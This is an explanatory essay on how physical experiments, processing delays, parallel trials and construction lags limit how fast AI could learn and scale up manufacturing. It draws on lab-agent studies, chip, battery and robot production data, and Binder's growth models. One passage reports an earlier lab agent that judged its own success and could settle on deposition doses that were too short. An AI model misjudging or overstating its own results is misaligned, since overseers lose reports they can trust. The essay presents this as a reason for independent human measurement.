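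The agent received the rate at which each material had built up in earlier runs, from the laboratory's archive. According to those rates, the first mirror should have been within about 0.5% of the right thickness, but the actual error was 20%. After the agent received the measurements and revised its recipe, the error fell to 2.26%, and a second revision reduced it to 0.79%.

The large first error shows how misleading a good record can be. Either the rates had changed since the earlier runs, or the new control software affected the result. The researchers had planned to run a human-written recipe on the new software, which would have helped distinguish these explanations, but they never did.

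The agent learned quickly after that because the physics was simple. A layer's thickness is its deposition rate multiplied by the deposition time, and a scan of reflected X-rays gives the thickness of both layers in a pair. If a layer comes out 20% too thick, dividing its deposition time by 1.2 should correct most of the error. One measurement can therefore replace many pass-or-fail trials. The result shows that an AI can complete learning cycles on real equipment, where the first calculation turned out to be badly wrong. It doesn't show that AI learns faster than people, because an engineer could have made the same correction and Penkov and colleagues did not compare the two.

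The agent also depended on human know-how. The researchers amended its instructions seven times, three times to add knowledge that the records lacked. In one of those three, they told it to check that the plasma had started over both materials before letting either reach the glass. In the motor plant, an AI that had to discover such things itself would use some of its trials to learn how to run a valid trial.

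Some of the obstacles came from the machine's software rather than from physics. The software accepted one form of command and then discarded it without any record, so a caller would believe that a power supply was on when it was off. A learner that misunderstands what it has just done will draw the wrong lesson from the result, however well it reasons. Checking the machine's state after each command solves this problem, and a superintelligence could presumably learn to do so after one failure.

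An agent can also be wrong about whether it has succeeded. Penkov and colleagues describe an earlier agent that tuned a simulated version of atomic layer deposition, a method that builds up a film by exposing a surface to doses of gas. Each dose has to be long enough to cover the surface fully, but the agent judged its own success and could settle on doses that were too short. This partly supports Reed's doubt that a system can judge work it does not yet understand, though an independent measurement of the film would have exposed the mistake. Penkov and colleagues guarded against this kind of mistake by having people enter every measurement that counted towards the score.

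Another case suggests that algorithms can miss lessons in their own data. An automated system used Bayesian optimisation to grow films with as little disorder as possible and reached 182 on a scale where lower is better. Penkov and colleagues report that a person who followed growth rules derived from the optimiser's data then reached 163. The data evidently contained a pattern that the optimiser had not fully used, and a more intelligent learner might have found it without help. But the person had the advantage of going second, so we can't infer from this comparison how many trials better reasoning would have saved.

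### How close people are to the minimum

These results lend support to both sides of the debate. Better reasoning gets more out of ten trials, but noise sets a minimum number of trials that no reasoning can reduce. How much a superintelligence could improve on good engineers depends on how many more trials than this minimum they now need. If engineers typically need twice as many trials as an ideal learner, a superintelligence could at most halve the number, but if they need 50 times as many, it could learn dramatically faster.

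Researchers can calculate this distance in a simulated process, because they know its equations and can choose how much noise to add. *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models* (2026) tests models in a suitable setting, simulated atomic layer deposition, where the experimenters control the quality of the feedback and have a good idea of the steps a human expert would take. Researchers could give a mathematically ideal learner the same starting knowledge as the engineers and AI models, then count the trials that each needed as the noise increased. Each should repeat the task many times. Yanguas-Gil (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools*, points out that language models can respond differently to identical prompts, so one successful run is weak evidence of what a model usually does.

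The simulated result would then need checking on a few real machines. A simulator contains only the effects its makers included, so players never lose time to a cause that nobody had thought of. In a real plant, finding out which variable matters may take more trials than finding its best value. If AI systems approached the ideal in simulation but did no better than engineers on real equipment, they would probably be lacking knowledge of the plant, which faster reasoning alone could not supply.

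### Robots that practise on real parts

A robot practising in the motor plant would face the same limits, but with far more trials. The robot arm that had learned to screw on nuts in simulation succeeded 37.5% of the time with real ones. If the plant let such a robot practise on real bolts, with one attempt every 30 seconds, it would make 60 attempts in half an hour and fail about 37 times. Knowing only whether each attempt succeeded would provide nearly one bit of information per attempt, by the formula at the start.

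At a success rate of 99.9%, the robot would fail about once every eight hours. Collecting another 37 failures would take almost two weeks, and each attempt would provide only about a hundredth of a bit of information. A robot that learns only from success and failure will therefore improve quickly at first, then more slowly as it becomes reliable enough to be useful.

Better measurement can delay this slowdown. If the robot records the force and angle throughout each turn, it may notice that a nut nearly jammed before going on. It can also make the task harder on purpose by starting the nut at an angle, oiling the bolt or moving faster than the production line requires. A robot that fails half the time at these harder tasks would learn more per hour than one that repeats an easy task successfully. An intelligent learner should be good at inventing such conditions, but it may still have to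 wait for rare faults to occur, such as a flawed thread on a new supplier's nut.

Proving that the robot has improved also takes time. The plant would need about 2,300 attempts with each version of the robot's software to tell a 98% success rate from a 99% one, with the same risks of error as in the chip example. At 30 seconds each, that is about 19 hours per version. Forethought expects AI to become at least as sample-efficient as people, but even a perfect learner would need about that many attempts to prove it had improved if the plant accepted only success and failure counts as evidence. A few hundred attempts might be enough if the plant also accepted the force recordings and they showed that the jamming had stopped.

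## How long physical trials take and how many can run at once

A learner that needs only a few physical trials still has to wait for each one to finish. Suppose a plant improves a process through ten learning cycles in a row, each with eight weeks of processing and four weeks of analysis. The ten cycles take 120 weeks. An AI system that did the analysis instantly would finish in 80 weeks, only one and a half times as fast. If it also chose its trials so well that three cycles were enough, it would finish in 24 weeks, all of them spent on processing. In this plant, reducing the number of cycles through better choice of trials saves much more time than speeding up the analysis.

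Nvidia, TSMC and the software company Synopsys reported speeding up certain calculations for chip lithography masks by a factor of 40 to 60. Wang (2026) points out in *Between Spark and Silicon* that wafers did not move through the plant correspondingly faster. Wang also describes a hypothetical custom chip project in which design and checking take 70% of the time and making and testing the physical chip take 30%. If AI reduced the 70% to nothing, the project would be only 3.3 times as fast.

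Getting a chip right the first time could save more time. In a 2024 industry survey that Wang cites, respondents said that only 14% of chip projects succeeded with their first physical version. The survey was self-reported and had a commercial sponsor, but it suggests that most projects have to send at least one corrected design through the plant. An AI that found the mistakes beforehand would save the time those extra runs take.

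### How long real processes take

The chip figures in the table come from Yinug's *Chipmakers Are Ramping Up Production to Address Semiconductor Shortage* (2021) and from *Increasing Chip Production* (2022), both published by the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group. The battery figures come from *Bayesian hierarchical modelling for battery lifetime early prediction* (2022), and the car plant from Denain and Rivière's study of robot production. Damon Binder collected the other figures for his estimates of how fast an automated economy could grow.

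| Physical process | Time |
|---|---|
| Processing a wafer | 12 weeks on average, 14 to 20 for advanced chips |
| Packaging and testing the finished chips | Up to 6 weeks |
| Wearing out a fast-charged battery cell | 5 to 80 days, 26 on average |
| Curing precast concrete | About 2 weeks |
| Growing a drug in living cells | 30 to 60 days |
| Making a large power transformer | 3 months |
| Assembling an airframe | 9 to 12 months |
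| Tesla's Shanghai plant, from groundbreaking to trial cars | 8 months |
| Building a chip plant | 18 to 24 months |

A prototype takes at least as long as its slowest part. If engineers change a chip's design and need to see the packaged result, they may wait up to 26 weeks. Yet Yinug reports that perfecting a new chip's manufacturing process takes only about 24 weeks, enough for only two average wafer cycles in a row. Engineers must therefore learn much of what they need without waiting for finished wafers. They can measure wafers partway through, or run a few steps on test wafers. They can also hold some wafers just before the step they want to change, so each trial covers only the remaining steps.

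Much of the 12 weeks may be waiting. As *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (2026) explains, a wafer's cycle time consists of processing, waiting and transport. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the average wait is

u/(1 − u)

times the processing time, where u is the share of the time that the machine is busy. A batch waits as long as its own processing takes if the machine is busy half the time, four times as long at 80%, and 19 times as long at 95%. Real chip plants schedule their work and do much better than this, but they face the same trade-off. SIA reports that they ran at over 95% of capacity during the chip shortage, although the industry treats anything above 80% as full. That is a good way to make chips and a poor way to learn, because slow wafers delay the feedback that engineers use to raise yield, as *Dynamic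 Multi-Criteria Bottleneck Severity Index (DMBSI) for Semiconductor Wafer Manufacturing* (2026) notes.

A superintelligence in charge of a chip plant could give its experiments priority or keep some machines idle for them. Binder assumes that AI could cut most production times to a third, which would reduce the time to make an advanced wafer from 90 days to 30. Waiting lists can make other products look slower to build than they are. For example, customers may wait years for a power transformer that takes three months to make.

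Some steps are hard to hurry because of the materials. Concrete hardens as cement reacts with water, and engineers usually judge its strength after 28 days. Heat speeds up the reaction, but too much heat early on can leave the concrete weaker. Operators warm a furnace's new heat-resistant lining over several days, because water trapped inside could turn to steam and crack it. A new catalyst in an ammonia plant needs several days of exposure to hydrogen before it works properly. Binder treats such steps as physical limits that AI cannot remove, though he assumes that with AI, getting a heavy industrial plant running could take about a third as long overall.

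These steps delay the start of learning more than they slow the learning itself, since a plant doesn't reline its furnace for every trial. Smaller samples can also shorten a trial. The time heat takes to soak through a solid is proportional to the square of its thickness, so a block a fifth as thick warms through in a twenty-fifth of the time. A thinner sample wouldn't speed up curing if the resin's chemistry is what makes it slow, and it may not form the same bubbles as a whole motor.

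### When accelerated ageing tests mislead

Engineers can get an early answer from a lifetime test by heating the material so that it ages faster. If a single chemical reaction causes the ageing and follows the Arrhenius equation, the test runs faster than normal use by a factor of

e^((E/R) × (1/T1 − 1/T2))

where T1 is the absolute temperature in normal use, T2 is the temperature of the test, R is the gas constant and E measures how strongly the reaction responds to heat. Suppose the motor plant's resin has an E of 100 kilojoules per mole and runs at 150°C. At 180°C it ages about 6.6 times as fast, so the 5,000-hour test takes 32 days instead of seven months. At 200°C it takes about ten days.

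A hot test can overestimate the resin's life if the resin can fail in more than one way. Suppose that in normal use, oxidation would destroy it after 20 years and moisture after ten. At the test temperature, oxidation runs 20 times as fast and moisture damage only four times as fast. Oxidation therefore destroys the sample after one year, while moisture would have taken two and a half. Engineers who multiply one year by 20 will predict a life of 20 years, but the motors will fail after ten. A hot test can also underestimate the resin's life if the resin softens at a temperature it would never reach in use.

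Testing at several temperatures helps, because a change in the main cause of failure often shows up as a bend in the plotted results. But the bend may lie below the coolest temperature tested. A superintelligence could do better by chemically analysing the aged samples to check that the same reactions had occurred in each. It might also recognise from the chemistry that moisture was a danger and test its effects separately, but it would still need data on how fast moisture damages this particular resin.

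When wear depends on use rather than age, engineers can shorten a test by using the product more often. A fan motor that starts 20 times a day will start 109,500 times in 15 years. A test bench that starts it once a minute reaches that number in 76 days, without raising the temperature. The results will be misleading if the motor normally cools between starts, or if corrosion between starts causes much of the damage.

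A third possibility is to stop a battery test early and predict the rest. *Predicting Battery Lifetime Under Varying Usage Conditions from Early Aging Data* (2023) reports that models using data from early in a battery's life could make long-term predictions much sooner. The battery cells in the table lasted 797 charging cycles on average. If the first 100 cycles were enough to predict a cell's lifetime, each test would take a little over three days instead of 26.

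Early data can also fail to show which option is better. *Predicting the impact of formation protocols on battery lifetime immediately after manufacturing* (2022) compared fast and ordinary versions of formation, the first charging of a new battery cell at the end of its manufacture. The two groups of cells lost capacity at almost the same rate for about 250 cycles. Then both began to decline quickly, but the fast-formation cells lasted over 100 cycles longer. Comparing remaining capacity at 250 cycles would have given little reason to prefer either version.

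Another measurement might have revealed the difference sooner, and a superintelligence should be good at finding such measurements. But to confirm that an early sign predicts a late failure, it would have to let some cells fail, so early prediction would save time only after the first full-length tests.

### Which trials can run at the same time

Wearing out the 169 battery cells one after another would have taken about 12 years, but with cells tested side by side, no batch needed more than 80 days. *Interpretable Battery Cycle Life Range Prediction Using Early Degradation Data* (2022) describes tests of 124 of these cells in three batches, using 72 ways of charging. The batches began in May 2017, June 2017 and April 2018. More than nine months passed between the last two starts, far longer than any cell lasted, so something other than testing must have taken up most of that time.

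Such trials are easy to run in parallel because the researchers can list all the charging methods in advance. A search for one best setting is different, since each result affects what is worth trying next. If there are 1,000 possible values for the oven temperature at which the resin starts to bubble, a plant with one oven needs ten rounds of halving the range. With k ovens, it can divide the range into k + 1 parts in each round, so the number of rounds is about

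log(1,000)/log(k + 1)

Nine ovens need three rounds and 27 batches. Thirty-one ovens need two rounds and up to 62 batches, and finishing in a single round takes 999 ovens. If a round takes two days, going from one oven to nine saves 14 days, while going from 31 to 999 saves only two.

Running trials in parallel saves much more time when each trial is unlikely to succeed and reasoning can do little to narrow the search. If one recipe in 33,000 works and a failure gives no information about the others, ten machines will find it about ten times as fast as one. A superintelligence that understood a process well would choose informative trials, and its later choices would depend heavily on earlier results. It would need fewer trials in total, but running them in parallel would save less time.

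Some trials can't start until the object they need has been made. The motor plant can't test how its stamped sheets stack until it has made the die that stamps them. Laboratories also often save the slowest tests for the few candidates that have passed quicker ones. The robotic system in *Autonomous optimization of nonaqueous battery electrolytes via robotic experimentation and machine learning* (2021) first searched for battery liquids that conduct electricity well, then ran fast-charging tests on the best ones in complete cells. An AI could start the slow tests earlier, on liquids it expected to do well, but some of the cells it built would be wasted.

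The AI could also prepare for several results at once. If a batch of resin can turn out in three ways, and each calls for a different next batch, the plant can start all three next batches before the result is in and keep only the useful one. Doing this five rounds ahead would take 243 batches for the last round alone. With good predictions, the AI could run far fewer batches by skipping those for unlikely results.

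Testing more machines at once also reveals rare faults, but not faults that appear only after long use. If a motor's insulation always wears through in its sixth year, running a thousand motors for a week won't reveal the problem.

AI's ability to produce ideas easily can make the shortage of equipment worse. Wang warns that AI agents can propose more chip designs than the checking tools and engineers can handle, so that fewer changes are accepted even though more are proposed. If an AI suggested 10,000 oven schedules to a plant with ten ovens, and each batch took two days, running them all would take 2,000 days. The AI would have to rank the schedules well enough that the plant could skip nearly all of them.

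### What copies of one AI can learn from each other

Copies of one AI in many plants could divide up the trials. A thousand motor plants could each cure a few batches at a slightly different temperature, and every copy could study all the results. If each plant also switched between temperatures in a random order, the copies could separate the effect of temperature from the effect of the plant.

How useful this is depends on how similar the plants are. Suppose the best temperature varies between plants with a standard deviation of s, and one trial in a given plant measures that plant's best temperature with an error of σ. Knowing the average of a very large number of other plants is then worth

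σ²/s²

trials in the new plant. With σ at 6°C, it is worth 100 trials if plants typically differ by 0.6°C, but only four if they differ by 3°C and one if they differ by 6°C. Statisticians call models of this kind hierarchical, and the battery researchers behind *Bayesian hierarchical modelling for battery lifetime early prediction* used one on cells that had gone through different charging methods.

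Differences in machines and local conditions increase s. One plant may have an older oven, harder water or more humid summers than another. The AI can correct for differences it has measured. If it knows that older ovens run 4°C hot near the door, it can adjust for this and pool the data from old and new ovens. An unmeasured difference can make shared experience misleading, because a copy may trust an average that doesn't apply to its plant.

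If plant owners kept their data apart, the early ramp-up would slow only a little, but later work on reliability would slow much more. In the first case, if the copies could learn from only ten well-studied plants instead of thousands, the shared knowledge would be worth 91 local trials instead of 100, because ten plants already give a good idea of the typical setting. But a fault that occurs once a decade at each plant would occur only about once a year across all ten, so the copies would have few examples of rare faults to learn from.

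Copies also share their mistakes. Wang notes that several AI agents may have the same training data and the same mistaken idea of what a design should do, so their agreement is weak evidence. If a thousand copies wrongly believe a new resin is safe at 160°C, they could spoil batches in a thousand plants on the same day. Trying the change in a few plants first would limit the damage but add another wait for results.

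### How fast the number of robots could grow

The number of machines limits how many trials can run at once, and people or robots have to build those machines. In their study for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, Denain and Rivière assumed that ordinary engineers, managers and workers would run the expansion of robot production. They mostly left out robots' help in building more robots. They therefore estimated what human industry could do without any gain from superintelligence.

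They first looked at products whose demand had suddenly jumped. The table shows the factor by which annual output grew each year, before and after the jump.

| Product | Yearly growth factor before | Yearly growth factor after |
|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 |
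| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1 | 4.65 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1 | 1.7 |

In the cases judged most comparable, the growth factor rose by 1.4 to 2.2 times. This range excludes synthetic rubber, which did far better, and the drones, which did worse. Even rubber took four years to grow from almost nothing into an industry. A similar shock could cut the doubling time of robot production to 5 to 8 months for four-legged robots, and 10 to 16 months for arms, wheeled robots and drones.

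They found that building a new factory for the expansion would take at least six to nine months in China and usually two years or more in the West, although converting a car plant could take as little as six to ten months. Most humanoid parts are plentiful except precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast spin into a slow, strong movement. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them, and the world makes enough of the scarcest kinds for about 500,000 humanoids a year if no other product uses any. They think reducer output could grow 10- to 30-fold in three years under strong demand, because making reducers does not require clean rooms or the extreme precision of chipmaking.

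The next table gives their estimates for a jump in demand at the end of 2027.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Clearly achievable per year by the end of 2030 | Plausible per year if expansion goes well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

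The wartime comparison alone would give 10 to 30 million humanoids a year. The estimates in the table are lower because manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building factories, and because reducers would remain scarce. Denain and Rivière also distrust the six-month doubling time for humanoids, because buyers now want them mainly for research and publicity.

These numbers matter more for how much work robots could do than for how fast an AI could learn simple manual tasks. A robot that tries to screw on a nut every 30 seconds makes 2,880 attempts a day. If the 16,000 humanoids made in 2025 could all practise this, they would make 46 million attempts a day, probably more than a sample-efficient learner could use. A shortage of specialised equipment is more likely to slow learning. A company that wanted to run twice as many wafer experiments might have to wait for a new chip plant, however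 many humanoids it had.

### How delays limit growth

To show how delays affect an economy that only builds more of itself, Binder treats it as one stock of capital, K, which produces a × K of new capital each year. If new capital takes a time τ to become useful, the stock grows today by what it produced τ ago:

dK/dt = a × K(t − τ)

For an economy that grows at a constant rate g, this gives

g = a × e^(−gτ)

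With no lag, the growth rate g equals a, so if a is 2 per year, the economy doubles about every four months. A six-month lag lowers g to 1.13 per year and raises the doubling time to about seven months.

More productive machines help much less once lags are long compared with the doubling time. With no lag, raising a from 2 to 20 would cut the doubling time to under two weeks. With the six-month lag, the doubling time would fall only from seven months to about two and a half. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* also describes built-in delays in the software, chip design and chip production that AI progress depends on, with the longest probably in chip production.

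Slow learning has the same effect as slow construction. If each new plant needed another six months of learning before it produced anything, the lag would be a year and the doubling time nearly ten months. In practice, a plant usually produces something during its ramp-up, so the delay would slow growth less than this.

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* applied the same idea to his data on purchases between 398 American industries. With today's production methods, round-the-clock operation and no lags, physical output could double in about ten and a half months. An average lag of two years for buildings would raise that to 17 months. He estimates that the average lag is only about half the construction time, because the last materials arrive shortly before the building opens. With lags of six months for buildings and one month for equipment, and higher costs for mining and energy, he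 calculated a doubling time of about 14 months, or nine months if every plant ran nonstop.

Those figures are for an economy that reinvests everything it makes. With one plausible level of consumption, *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the doubling time at 2.2 years, or 1.2 years for plants that never stop.

In the third part of his series, Binder let production methods change, and his central estimate fell to between four and eight months. The estimate still relies only on existing methods or ones that industry used in the past. He removed the offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments that firms need only because they employ people. He assumed that AI would bring average plants closer to the best ones, and would build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, since a machine that lasts 30 years is wasteful in an economy that doubles in months. He also let industries return to older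 methods, some from as early as 1947, which used more labour and fewer machines. Construction would match the fastest speed anyone has demonstrated, with no regulatory delays.

Binder is most confident in the savings from removing people. Combined with older methods for the goods that are easiest to compare across the decades, those savings give a doubling time of about seven months. The shorter estimates depend on weaker evidence. For example, Anthropic's Claude guessed how much lighter each kind of equipment could be, without measurements. All these estimates again assume full reinvestment, and Binder did not recalculate the effect of more expensive raw materials.

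The estimate is also for an economy that already consists mainly of automated heavy industry. Binder writes in his AI Frontiers article that getting there would take several years, because today's economy has few robots and too few of the machine tools needed to make them. Electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time and two years the second.

Binder thinks that with better technology, a solar power system could reproduce itself much faster. He describes lightweight panels that last only a year, made partly from materials that nobody yet produces at scale, and calculates that such a system could double in between ten days and a month. At one doubling every 16 days, the number of panels would double almost 23 times within the first panels' one-year design life. Nearly all of the panels would go up before anyone knew whether the first ones would last the year,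 so the builders would have to rely on accelerated tests of the new materials.

Someone who reposted Forethought's interview with Binder on an online forum objected that his work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. This is correct, since the tables of industrial purchases record how much steel a machine needs, but not whether AI will be able to make the machine unaided or whether governments will allow it. Binder largely agrees. He thinks economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen, which may be right but is a claim about technology. He adds that leaving a few tasks to humans would make little difference at first. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. But his estimates, like most published doubling times, leave out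 the time needed for learning.

### Timing the next ramp-ups

Better factory records would largely show how much a superintelligence could speed up physical trials. When an AI system helps to start up a production line, engineers could log how many hours of each learning cycle go to processing, waiting, transport and analysis. A superintelligence could make each cycle up to ten times as fast if analysis and avoidable waiting took up nine-tenths of the time, but only up to 1.25 times as fast if they took up a fifth.

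Researchers could also measure how much parallel trials and pooled experience help. They could give the same AI system one, four or sixteen sets of equipment for the same problem and count the days it took to reach a target yield. They could also start the system in similar new plants with records from zero, ten or a hundred other plants, and count the local trials it still needed.

Testing Binder's growth rates would require a larger trial. A company or government could build an industrial zone where AI systems run the factories that make machine tools, robots and building parts. It could then publish what the zone buys from outside, how many hours people work there and how long each new plant takes to reach full output. If the zone still depended on outside suppliers and human repair crews after several generations of plants, the full automation Binder assumes would not have arrived. If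 that dependence shrank and each plant reached full output faster than the last, researchers could measure the doubling time directly.
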